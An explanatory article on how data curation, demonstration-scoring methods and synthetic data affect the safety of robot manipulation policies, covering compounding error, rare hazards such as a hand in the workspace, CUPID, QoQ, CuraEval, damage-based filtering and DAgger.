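# Data curation and synthetic data for safer robot learning: when generated data helps and when it hides failures

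## How training data shapes what a robot does

In robot learning, a robot's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Much current work on manipulation, the handling of objects with arms and hands, relies on recordings of people controlling a robot as it does a task. Developers curate this data by filtering and reweighting the recordings, and they add synthetic data made with simulators and generative models. Both practices change how often mistakes and dangerous situations appear in the data, and so affect how the robot responds to them.

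### From demonstrations to a policy

The program that controls such a robot, called its policy, takes in the latest observations and returns the next actions. A demonstration is one recorded example of a task. People usually record demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot with a matching pair of "leader" arms, a virtual-reality controller or a similar device while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands.

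In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes a training step in which the model receives the images and the robot's state from one moment of a recording and predicts the next action. The training procedure compares this prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Behaviour cloning repeats this step over a whole collection of demonstrations. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss *L*(π_θ(*o*), *a*) over recorded pairs of an observation *o* and an action *a*. In its plain form, that average contains no term for whether the task succeeded or how close the arm came to a person, so these factors influence training only through the choice of recordings.

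A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers commonly start from a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and attach a component that produces movements. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which takes three camera images, 14 numbers for the state of the two arms, and the instruction. It outputs a chunk of 30 joint-position targets, which the robot follows at 30 per second, so each prediction covers one second of movement.

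A robot's performance also depends on how the parts of its model are connected. Allshire and colleagues compared three ways of connecting a vision-language model to the component that produces movements, using the same vision-language model and the same 7,000 hours of recordings each time. The mean success rates were 0%, 3.6% and 32.8%.

### The supply of robot data

Language models started from a large stock of existing text. Potter puts GPT-3's training set at about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of some 300 trillion tokens of accessible, good-quality text. Robotics has no comparable stock of data. Every hour of teleoperation requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene, and Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, add maintenance and safety supervision to these requirements.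 Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work hard to record, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recorded data is useful for training.

Recordings from one robot also transfer badly to others, so each combination of arm, sensors and control method has its own small pool of data. *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on a model for humanoid robots, calls these pools "data islands."

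The largest open collection by hours is ABC-130K, which Allshire and colleagues released with their models. In the table below, the ABC-130K row comes from their paper and the other rows come from Ye and colleagues, who give slightly different figures for ABC-130K (3,591 hours and 197 tasks).

| Data set | Episodes | Hours | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (2026) | 134,806 | 3,553 | 195 |
| AgiBot World Beta (2025) | 1 million | 2,976 | 217 |
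| RoboMIND 2.0 (2026) | 310,000 | over 1,000 | 739 |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 | 350 | 86 |
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 2.4 million | not listed | 527 |

Episode counts are a poor way to compare the datasets in these rows. By the listed figures, an average ABC-130K episode lasts about 95 seconds, while an average AgiBot episode lasts about 11. Open X-Embodiment, the largest by episodes, pools recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because its quality varies widely and its labels are noisy.

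Companies hold more data than this. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026), Nvidia trained GR00T 2, the model it presented in November 2026, on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, more than six times the length of ABC-130K. Teleoperation was only about 5% of the training data. Another 10,184 hours came from people using hand-held grippers, and 402,730 hours were video from head-mounted cameras worn by people at work. The Russian news report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) adds that Nvidia has made 100,000 hours of the video publicly available under the name Human-1M.

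Human video is cheap to collect because nobody has to operate a robot. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the startup Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York for free so that it could record its cleaners through cameras under the brims of their caps. But human video contains no robot actions, so developers have to reconstruct the hand movements and map them onto a robot.

Human video seems to help. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the EgoScale experiments, in which task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. Training also used about 50 hours of matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data. Nvidia then built GR00T N1.7 on that corpus, whereas the previous version had relied on a few thousand hours of teleoperation. According to the Russian report, success on a real robot rose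 from 50% to 70% when Nvidia increased the share of its human video used to train GR00T 2 from none to all. The developers made these measurements themselves, and they measured only task completion.

### Compounding error

A cloned policy trains on the situations that the demonstrator got into, but once it runs, its own actions determine the next situation. Suppose an arm reaches for a cup and the gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the left. The operators always centred the gripper, so hardly any recording shows the right action from this position, and the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. The gripper closes on the rim and tips the cup, and no demonstration contains a tipped cup. Researchers call this compounding error. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) places it at the centre of the safety problem for long tasks, because an early error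 can have no effect until the robot touches something much later.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task consists of *T* decisions, and each step receives a penalty from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Let ε be the chance that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. For simplicity, assume ε is the same at every step.

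Up to its first mistake the policy follows the demonstrator's path exactly and costs the same. The chance that the first mistake falls on step *t* is at most ε. In the worst case every step from there to the end costs 1, and there are *T* − *t* + 1 of them. Adding up over all steps gives

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≤ J(demonstrator) + ε*T*²

where J is the expected total cost. With ε at one in a thousand, the extra cost is at most 10 steps' worth in a task of 100 decisions, and at most 40 in a task of 200. Mistakes without after-effects would cost 0.1 and 0.2.

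The assumptions matter as much as the formula:

- The cost of a single step has a ceiling. An injury fits badly into a scale on which the worst step counts as 1 and a clumsy one as, say, 0.2.
- ε refers to fresh situations from the demonstrator's distribution. Low error on the training recordings themselves does not establish it.
- Each action either matches the demonstrator's or does not, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Real joint angles never match exactly, so anyone applying the bound has to choose a tolerance and hope that drift within it is harmless.
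- After a mistake, nothing improves. This is the pessimistic part. A policy that finds its way back to familiar situations does far better, which is the reason for collecting recovery data.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces *T*. A policy that carried out each of ABC's one-second chunks to the end would make about 95 decisions in an average episode, compared with about 2,850 if it made a new decision at every step. The safety drawback is that such a policy could take up to a second to react to anything new in front of it.

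Allshire and colleagues compared their models' error on held-out demonstrations with their real-world performance, and found that the relationship depended on how error was measured. Validation loss, the training objective computed on recordings kept out of training, had no significant correlation with real-world performance, and in one run it rose while the robot improved. The distance between predicted and recorded actions on held-out data did correlate with performance, but they warn that such measures cannot reliably predict success rates or reveal failure modes.

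### Task success and safety

Suppose a robot arm carries cups from a dispenser to a tray next to a person who is working. It delivers the cup in all 200 runs, so its success rate is 100%, but in nine of those runs the gripper passes hazardously close to the person's hand, three centimetres away at full speed. A second arm that stops whenever a hand comes near and sometimes abandons the cup would have a lower success rate but be safer.

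Most robot-learning experiments would record only the 200 cups. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluation that reports only task success can hide that the gripper let the object slip or squeezed it too hard. They point to SoftVTBench, a set of tests with soft objects that measures slipping and excessive compression separately, so a nominal success can still count as bad handling.

Kim and colleagues define safety as preventing, detecting and mitigating failures that can cause physical harm, damage objects, break constraints or leave the task in a state from which it cannot recover. They count reliability or robustness as evidence of safety only if a study ties it to fewer hazards. This rule is strict and, particularly for data, sensible. If an operator's demonstration swings past a colleague's hand and still delivers the cup, a filter for successful episodes keeps it, and behaviour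 cloning then trains the policy to make the same motion.

### A hand in the workspace

Now suppose that in ordinary use a hand enters this arm's workspace in 1 of every 2,000 episodes. The figure is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic. Write *p* for the rate, here 0.0005. One episode contains no hand with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent episodes contain none with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

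At this rate, the chance of having no example of a hand is about 61% in 1,000 episodes and 0.7% in 10,000. ABC-130K has about 690 episodes per task on average, and a task of that size would have a 71% chance of containing no example.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because hands tend to appear in clusters, when one operator is careless or one shift is crowded. If they appeared only in runs of five consecutive episodes, at the same overall rate, 10,000 episodes would contain one such run on average, and the chance of having none would be about 37% instead of 0.7%. The formula also assumes that people record data under the robot's working conditions. If the collection site keeps bystanders away from the arm, the rate in the recordings is zero, and more recording will not help. Videos of people show many hands but may not supply the missing examples either, because those hands are mostly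 doing the task and are seldom something a robot should avoid.

A few examples don't solve the problem either. Ten thousand episodes would contain five hands on average. Those five contribute about one part in 2,000 of the average loss that behaviour cloning minimises, so ignoring hands completely would barely raise a policy's training loss.

The same formula applies to testing. If *p* now stands for a robot's true failure rate, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, so a developer needs about 6,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 2,000. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer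 needs about 9,500 trials.

Published tests use far fewer trials than this. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task in their comparisons of model designs, a respectable number for real hardware, but even a perfect score over 50 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of 6%. According to Infobae, Nvidia's smaller GR00T 2 model served popcorn in all 48 of its trials, which also puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 6%. Running 6,000 trials at the average length of an ABC-130K episode would take one robot roughly 158 hours, not counting the time needed to reset scenes.

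At the assumed rate of 1 in 2,000, only about three of the 6,000 trials would involve a hand, too few to show much about how the robot responds to one. A developer can instead stage the event. Sixty staged trials without contact would put the rate of mishandled hands below about 5%, which corresponds to less than one in 40,000 ordinary episodes, as long as the staged hands resemble real ones and the assumed rate is right.

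Data choices affect this problem through selection, generation and testing. Selection determines which recordings the policy copies. *Ego Guidance* (2026), for example, kept only the successful episodes of DROID and dropped those without motion or valid labels. Filtering for success can also discard a run that the operator stopped because a hand appeared. Generation adds episodes from simulators or from world models, which are learned models that predict the results of a robot's actions, usually as video. Testing determines how many encounters with a hand support the claim that the robot is ready for use.

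## Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Curation usually starts with a program that scores each demonstration. The developer ranks the demonstrations by score and trains the policy only on the top fraction, for example the best half. Clear failures are easy to drop if someone has labelled them. Choosing among successful demonstrations that differ in speed, steadiness and method is harder. Researchers have built scores for this from the shape of the movement, the diversity of the collection, the statistical link between states and actions, and the estimated effect of each demonstration on the trained policy.

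### Scores from the recordings alone

The simplest scores need only the path of the gripper. Episode length counts time steps. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a jerk score averages its square over the episode. Spectral scores use a Fourier transform to split the motion into slow and fast oscillations. The power spectral density (PSD) score adds up the energy of the gripper's position over all frequencies, while spectral arc length measures how irregular the spectrum of the gripper's speed is. Developers keep the shortest or smoothest episodes, assuming that skilled operators move quickly and make few corrections. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two robot-data pipelines that already use such measures. JoyAI-RA 0.5 uses spectral and jerk scores, and WARP-RM sorts recordings of T-shirt folding into quality tiers by duration.

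Diversity scores serve coverage instead of skill. The input is the set of all gripper paths. A program compares the paths and computes an entropy *H* for the whole set, which is high when the paths have many distinct shapes. The contribution of demonstration *i* is the entropy that disappears without it:

s(i) = H(all demonstrations) − H(all except i)

The developer keeps the demonstrations with the largest contributions. Alternatively, the program builds the subset one demonstration at a time, always adding the one that raises the subset's entropy most.

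DemInf, the method in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), takes the recorded states and actions and estimates the mutual information between them:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

The first term is large when the recordings contain many different actions, and the second is small when the state nearly determines the action. DemInf keeps the trajectories with high mutual information, so it favours data that are varied overall but predictable from moment to moment. This suits behaviour cloning, since a policy cannot copy choices that depend on something it does not observe. The method needs no robot rollouts. A known weakness is that, when a collection covers several tasks, DemInf could keep only the easiest ones unless the estimate separates the task from the rest of the state.

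### How CUPID estimates a demonstration's effect

None of these scores depends on how the trained policy performs. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and labels each rollout a success or a failure. It then estimates how the success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It does this with influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating a training example's effect without retraining the model.

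Let θ be the policy's parameters, L(θ) the average loss over all *n* demonstrations, and ℓ(ξ, θ) the average loss over the *T* steps of one demonstration ξ. A rollout τ has return R(τ) = 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The expected return J(θ) equals twice the success rate minus 1, so raising J(θ) raises the success rate.

1. Training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero, ∇L(θ) = 0. With a small extra weight ε on ξ, the condition becomes ∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(ξ, θ) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives K·dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(ξ, θ) = 0, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The parameters therefore move by dθ/dε = −K⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ, θ).

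2. By the chain rule, the influence of ξ on expected return is Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇J(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ, θ).

3. Nobody can compute ∇J directly, because J depends on how the physical world responds. But J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts, and ∇p = p∇log p. The probability of a rollout is a product of the starting situation, the world's responses and the policy's choices, and only the choices depend on θ. Hence ∇J(θ) is the average, over rollouts, of R(τ) times the sum of ∇log π_θ(a′|s′) over the states s′ and actions a′ in the rollout.

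4. Substituting this into step 2 splits the influence into small parts. Each part links one step (s, a) of the demonstration to one step (s′, a′) of a rollout: ψ = −∇log π_θ(a′|s′)ᵀ K⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a). It is positive if more weight on the demonstrated step would make the rollout's action more likely. Then Ψ(ξ) is the average over rollouts of R(τ)/T times the sum of ψ over all pairs of steps.

5. CUPID estimates that average from *m* real rollouts. Deleting ξ changes the expected return by about −Ψ(ξ)/n, so the developer deletes the demonstrations with the lowest Ψ, or adds those with the highest Ψ from a new batch.

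Suppose one rollout succeeds and another fails, and a demonstration's summed influence, divided by *T*, is 3 on the actions of the success and 5 on those of the failure. Its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1. The demonstration supports both rollouts but supports the failure more, so CUPID would rank it low.

The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which rarely happens with large networks. K is also too large to invert, so Agia and colleagues approximate it with compressed gradients. Adding up individual influences ignores interactions between demonstrations. Two near-identical demonstrations may each look dispensable even though the policy needs one of them. Scoring a full data set takes about as much computation as training the policy.

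### Results with CUPID

Agia and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark and three tasks with a real robot arm. Each simulated task had 300 demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. The baselines were DemInf, random selection, two methods that compare states in the demonstrations with states in rollouts, and an oracle with access to the true quality labels.

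In simulation, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the best human quality ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's selection matched or beat those trained on DemInf's. The best results came from a variant of CUPID that gives half its weight to a quality score, which penalises demonstrations with erratic influences. On Transport, a two-armed task, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected by this variant, beat the official version of the same policy type. The other two tasks were Lift, where about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, and Square, where removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

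The real-robot tasks used 120 to 160 demonstrations, which CUPID scored from 25 rollouts. For tying a rope in a figure of eight, curation raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over two kinds of curation: deleting old data and adding new data.

In a task called TuckBox, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Twice as many demonstrations showed sliding the bin as lifting and placing it. Before testing, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. When trained on data curated with CUPID, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf and the variant with the quality score did not help, because lifting varied more between recordings and so looked like lower-quality data.

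In a third task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, upwards if another book lay on top. White backgrounds appeared more often with horizontal pulling in the recordings, and the policy learned this association, so it pulled horizontally in front of a white background and the upper book fell. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. Each policy had only 25 test rollouts, and 21 successes in 25 are compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 95%, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size. The success label happens to cover physical damage here because a fallen book counts as a failure. If the upper book had been knocked hard but stayed on the shelf, the return would still have been 1.

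### QoQ and DataMIL

Quality over Quantity, or QoQ, replaces the scored rollouts with a small set of good demonstrations, typically ten. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, train a policy on all the data and then compute, for every recorded step, the direction in which that step pushes the policy's parameters. The score of a training step is its highest similarity to any step in the good set:

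score(s, a) = max over (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a)

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the action, scaled to length 1. QoQ averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the best trajectories whole. Taking the maximum matters because a good example of placing a can says little about how to reach for it. Keeping whole trajectories matters because selection by single steps filled the data with moments of grasping and left out the approach.

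In simulation, the training set held 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. Successful attempts supplied 99.4% of the steps QoQ selected, and the resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When a real arm had to grasp a banana, with 60 successful and 40 failed recordings to select from, QoQ reached 86.7% and the best competitor 56.7%. In another test, the recordings showed a peach, a mango, a snack and gum, and ten banana recordings served as the good set. Training on the best-scoring half gave 93.3% success with bananas.

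Lee and colleagues compared QoQ with training on all data and with two methods that retrieve recordings similar to the good set, but not with random subsets, CUPID or DemInf. They also usually gave the method the number of successful recordings to keep. In the can and banana tests, a developer with success labels could have deleted the failures directly, so the results mainly show that QoQ can find unlabelled failures.

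Lee and colleagues assume that lower loss on good recordings indicates a better policy, but Allshire and colleagues found no significant correlation between such a loss and real-world performance. A variant of QoQ avoids part of this problem by taking its examples from the policy's own rollouts and subtracting the scores that come from failed ones. On a cabinet-opening task, with 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts, it beat training on all the data.

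*DataMIL* (2025) estimates how the choice of training data changes a chosen measure for the target task, again loss on held-out demonstrations. It then searches a large existing collection for the data that should improve that measure most. The estimate takes several times as much computation as training a policy on everything, and the experiments mostly targeted single tasks.

### CuraEval: curation against random subsets

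A policy trained on curated data can improve for reasons unrelated to the score, for example because a smaller set means more passes over each demonstration. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing against random subsets of the same size. They used three simulated RoboMimic tasks: placing a can, fitting a square nut over a peg, and Transport. Each task has 300 successful demonstrations of mixed skill. Six operators at three skill levels recorded those for the can and nut tasks. The researchers kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the demonstrations and fixed the number of training updates for each task and type of policy. The main study had 267 training runs and 44,100 test episodes.

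With this many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 25 comparisons of methods that make no difference would produce 1.25 false positives on average. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

Their first result is mathematical. The PSD score adds up squared Fourier components, and by Parseval's identity this sum depends only on the squared positions:

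W = T × Σ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (mean squared position)

Here *T* is the number of time steps and x(t) is the gripper's position at step *t*. Shuffling the positions into random order would leave W unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish a smooth path from a jerky one. Within each task, the mean squared position varies by only 3% to 5%, so W is roughly proportional to T². An episode of 360 steps scores about five times as high as one of 160, regardless of how smoothly the operator moved. On the nut task, the rank correlation between PSD and episode length was 0.999, and when half the demonstrations were kept, ranking by either one selected the same 150. This result applies to this score, not to spectral measures in general.

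The table lists mean success rates on the nut task for Diffusion Policy, a common type of robot policy. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

| Selection | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest episodes | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| PSD | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Spectral arc length | 63.3% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
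| Geometric entropy (diversity) | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Signature entropy (diversity) | 47.0% | 73.2% | 74.3% |

Three simple rules beat random selection after correction: the shortest episodes and the lowest jerk (77.6%) at 150 demonstrations, and a velocity-based spectral score (82.4%) at 225. CUPID's advantages over random selection did not hold after correction, although its ranking took 36 hours of GPU time before any final policies were trained.

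Selecting for diversity did the most harm. With 75 demonstrations, the geometric-entropy selector lowered success from 62.5% to 41.7% on the nut task and from 94.7% to 74.0% on the can task, and both losses were significant. Two further random subsets for the nut task reached 60.7% and 59.8%, so a lucky random control does not explain the gap. Of the 75 demonstrations the selector kept, 51 came from the lower-skill operators and two from the higher-skill ones. A clumsy path with a detour resembles no other path, so it scores high on diversity.

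Operator skill does not fully explain how well a selection works, though. Training on the 75 shortest episodes worked no better than training on a random 75, even though 60 of the shortest came from higher-skill operators. Two selection procedures using signature entropy picked the same number of recordings from each skill level, yet the resulting policies succeeded in 47.0% and 58.0% of trials.

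No selection significantly outperformed training on all the data on either the can or the nut task, but these results don't rule out a benefit from curation. For the velocity score at 225 demonstrations, the 95% interval for the difference from full data runs from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. For CUPID, it runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. Agia and colleagues had already found almost every demonstration on this task worth keeping. They reported clear gains on Transport, but Xu and colleagues did not test CUPID there, and their full-data policy succeeded in only 33.5% of trials because it had not finished learning.

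Xu and colleagues also changed their evaluation protocol during the study, which changed one of their conclusions. At first they tested several saved versions of each policy with 50 rollouts each and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 75% of episodes raised success on the nut task from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version of each policy, with 200 rollouts and a common random seed. For the same training runs, the success rate was now 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the selected episodes. A second type of policy showed the same reversal, from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 1.0.

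Picking the best of several noisy measurements tends to overstate a policy's success rate, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the full-data score rose when the practice stopped. With 50 rollouts and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, so noise could plausibly have contributed. Published studies use protocols similar to both of these, so reported gains of five or ten points are hard to compare across papers.

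The study was limited to policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images, and it used no real robots. The diversity selectors are simplified adaptations that leave out parts of the published methods, so their losses in these comparisons are not direct evidence against the original methods. The researchers fixed the groups of comparisons for the Holm correction after seeing early results, and they call the study exploratory.

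### Recordings with known defects

RoboMimic's demonstrations all succeed, so CuraEval shows little about datasets that contain outright errors. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), Aarav Bedi deliberately corrupted 40% of the demonstrations from a simple pick-and-place simulator. In one condition the defects were subtle, such as tremor, noise or an early cut-off. In another, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object on the way to the goal.

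Bedi measured how well seven scores detected the defects and how well the policies performed after filtering. The detection measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For subtle defects, an outlier detector applied to summaries of the actions reached 0.97. Filtering with it raised the success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% from perfectly clean data, although success rates in this condition varied widely between training runs.

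The early drops were much harder to filter out, and the same outlier detector fell to 0.54. Smoothness scored 0.24, meaning it usually rated the defective recordings higher. Filtering by it gave 27.3% success, against 36.0% with no filtering, though with three training runs per condition that loss is within the noise. The only clear improvement came from a score that compares where the arm went in each recording with where it went in the most similar ones. It raised success to 48.0%, which by these figures is about halfway to the 62.7% from clean data, though Bedi describes the recovery as about a third. Bedi's explanation for the contrast is that tremor averages out over many demonstrations, while a consistently wrong action at one point in the task does not.

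Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, moved the test to LIBERO, a simulator with more realistic contact physics, and used 16 clean demonstrations and 64 early drops. Five scores at first separated the two groups perfectly, but the early drops all ran to the 500-step time limit, while the clean demonstrations averaged 325 steps. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROC of these five scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

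Better detection of defective demonstrations also did not predict a better policy. A score for the timing of the gripper's release had the highest AUROC (0.80), but the policy trained on its selection succeeded in only 13.3% of trials. A score for similarity to the average clean path had an AUROC of 0.64, and its policy succeeded in 90.0%. These figures need caution because every selection kept 60 of the 80 recordings, and at least 44 of those 60 were defective. The share of clean data alone therefore cannot explain the rise from 3.3% without filtering to 90.0%. Several scores also used known clean demonstrations as a reference, which a developer with an unsorted collection would not have.

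*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested scoring each phase of the task with its own metric. On three LIBERO tasks with five training runs per condition, this was never the best strategy.

Filtering can discard useful data even when it finds real errors. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a real-robot test in which researchers removed recordings whose written instruction did not match the motion. Average success was 78.8%, against 73.8% without filtering, but the policy placed objects successfully in only 40.0% of trials. The paper attributes the weak placement to the loss of examples of fine control, which were sound even where the instruction was wrong. Correcting the instructions instead of removing the recordings keeps those examples.

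### From better data to a safer robot

Suppose an operator is moving cups when a colleague reaches into the workspace. The operator stops, waits five seconds for the hand to leave, and finishes. The episode lasts 15 seconds instead of ten. It is the most useful recording in the set for safety, and most of these scores would count against it:

- Episode length puts it among the slow episodes, and its PSD score is about 2.25 times the usual value. A sudden stop also adds jerk.
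- DemInf may treat the stop as unpredictable, particularly if the recorded state describes the arm and the cup but not the hand.
- CUPID finds little value in it if no hand appears in the rollouts. Training on "stop here" may even make the usual successful movement less likely, which gives a negative score.
- QoQ finds no match for the waiting steps if the good examples contain no hand, and those steps make up a third of the episode's average.

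A diversity score might keep the recording because it is unusual, but it would keep clumsy detours for the same reason. In the earlier example, where a hand appears in five of the 10,000 episodes, a developer who kept the shortest half could lose all five, while keeping a random half would do so only about 3% of the time.

This argument is based on how the scores work, not on an experiment. The closest evidence is TuckBox, where DemInf and the quality score undervalued the less uniform but more robust strategy. Short paths can also be risky, because the quickest way around an obstacle runs close to it. *Towards Safe Imitation Learning via Potential Field-Guided Flow Matching* (2025) notes that demonstrations from a simulated agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) tended to follow obstacles closely.

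Two studies measured physical contact or damage directly. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generated demonstrations in simulation and checked the successful ones for unwanted contact, excessive insertion force and displaced containers. When generation did not penalize such contact, only 31% of the successful demonstrations passed these checks on a task with a banana and a bowl, and 24% on a task with a peg and a hole. Filtering only for task success would have kept the rest as well. The contact filter cut unwanted contact in the data from 21.3 to 8.1 newton-seconds on the banana task, and from 73.0 to 3.3 on the peg task. These figures are for the demonstrations, not for the policy trained on them.

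Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, did measure the policy. Their simulator gives each object a health value of 100 and subtracts damage from force, heat or liquid. For force, the damage at each moment is

d = Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

where F₁ is the contact force along the direction in which the object accelerates, F₂ is the remaining force, E is the load the object tolerates, and α, β and Λ set how sensitive it is. The researchers collected demonstrations of five household tasks, half of them with a live display of the damage. They then trained policies on all the recordings and on only those in which no object's health fell below 95.

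The policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every trial, but only 35% of its trials were free of significant damage. Across the five tasks, filtering by damage substantially raised the rate of safe completion with little loss of task success. However, the filter discards any recovery that follows a damaging mistake. A version that removes only the steps leading up to the damage, and so keeps the recovery, also made the policies safer.

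On a real arm, with 20 trials per policy over two tasks, the policy trained on filtered data behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, for example by spilling water on a laptop, while the comparison policy did so in 75%. Task success was nearly the same, at 75% and 70% respectively. But the comparison policy learned only from demonstrations recorded without the damage display, while the filtered set included demonstrations recorded with and without it. The real-robot result therefore combines the effects of filtering and of more careful operators, and only the simulated tests separate them.

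Both studies concern damage to objects and the robot, not contact with people. CUPID's derivation could be applied to contact with people because it works for any return. For example, a developer could set R to −1 whenever the gripper comes too close to a hand, whether or not the cup arrives. At the earlier rate of one hand in 2,000 episodes, a batch of 100 rollouts has only about a 5% chance of including a hand, so the developer would have to stage the encounters. The training set would also need some correct responses to a hand, because the developer can only use scores to select from existing recordings.

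## Teaching recovery from mistakes

Curation can only select from existing recordings, and few of them show a robot recovering from a mistake. Ye and colleagues observe that developers often discard failed and nearly failed episodes or give them only a coarse label. A policy trained on the remaining successes has hardly any examples of the states it reaches after its first error, so its errors compound.

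In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy trained only on successful attempts could recover from mistakes. They trained it on 50 successful robot demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks, then started the robot either from a normal position or just after a failed attempt, for example holding a brush that had missed its tube. The policy completed 30 of 80 trials from normal positions and none of 80 from the failures. When they added 300 recordings per task of people succeeding at it, the policy completed 36 trials from normal positions and still none from the failures.

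### What a failed episode is good for

Adding failed episodes to the training set does not solve this, because behaviour cloning makes every recorded action more likely, whatever its outcome. If a recording shows the gripper arriving beside a cup and closing on the rim, the policy learns to close on the rim. The early drops in Bedi's demonstrations lowered success rates this way.

A developer can instead treat the episode as a negative example and train the policy to make the actions in it less likely. This does not teach the policy what the robot should have done. It also penalises good actions, since most of a failed episode may be fine. In this case, the reach towards the cup was sound until the last centimetre.

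Another option is to keep the state and discard the action. A new recording starts with the gripper off-centre, and a person or a program backs it off, centres it and continues. This supplies the missing examples in a form behaviour cloning can use directly, and most of the methods below work this way.

Failed episodes can also supply labels for a value function, a model that estimates how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current situation. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as the gripper closes on the rim, training can penalise that action without penalising the reach. A reward model similarly scores how well an action or a whole episode went. *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites RECAP, a 2025 method from the company Physical Intelligence that combines corrections with a learned value function over several rounds of training.

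A success or failure label alone is a weak basis for teaching a robot to recover from mistakes. Ye and colleagues want data sets to record when the failure began, its cause, how the objects and the robot changed, how the robot tried to recover, and the result.

### DAgger

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the classic procedure for collecting corrections. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

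1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, including those after its mistakes.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

For plain behaviour cloning, the worst-case extra cost was ε*T*², where *T* is the number of decisions and ε the error rate. After enough rounds, DAgger yields a policy whose extra cost is at most about *u*ε*T*, plus a constant. Here ε is the error on states that the learned policies visited, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake in at most five extra steps, and each step costs 1, then *u* is at most 5. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 200, the main term is then at most 5 × 0.001 × 200 = 1, compared with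 40 under the earlier bound.

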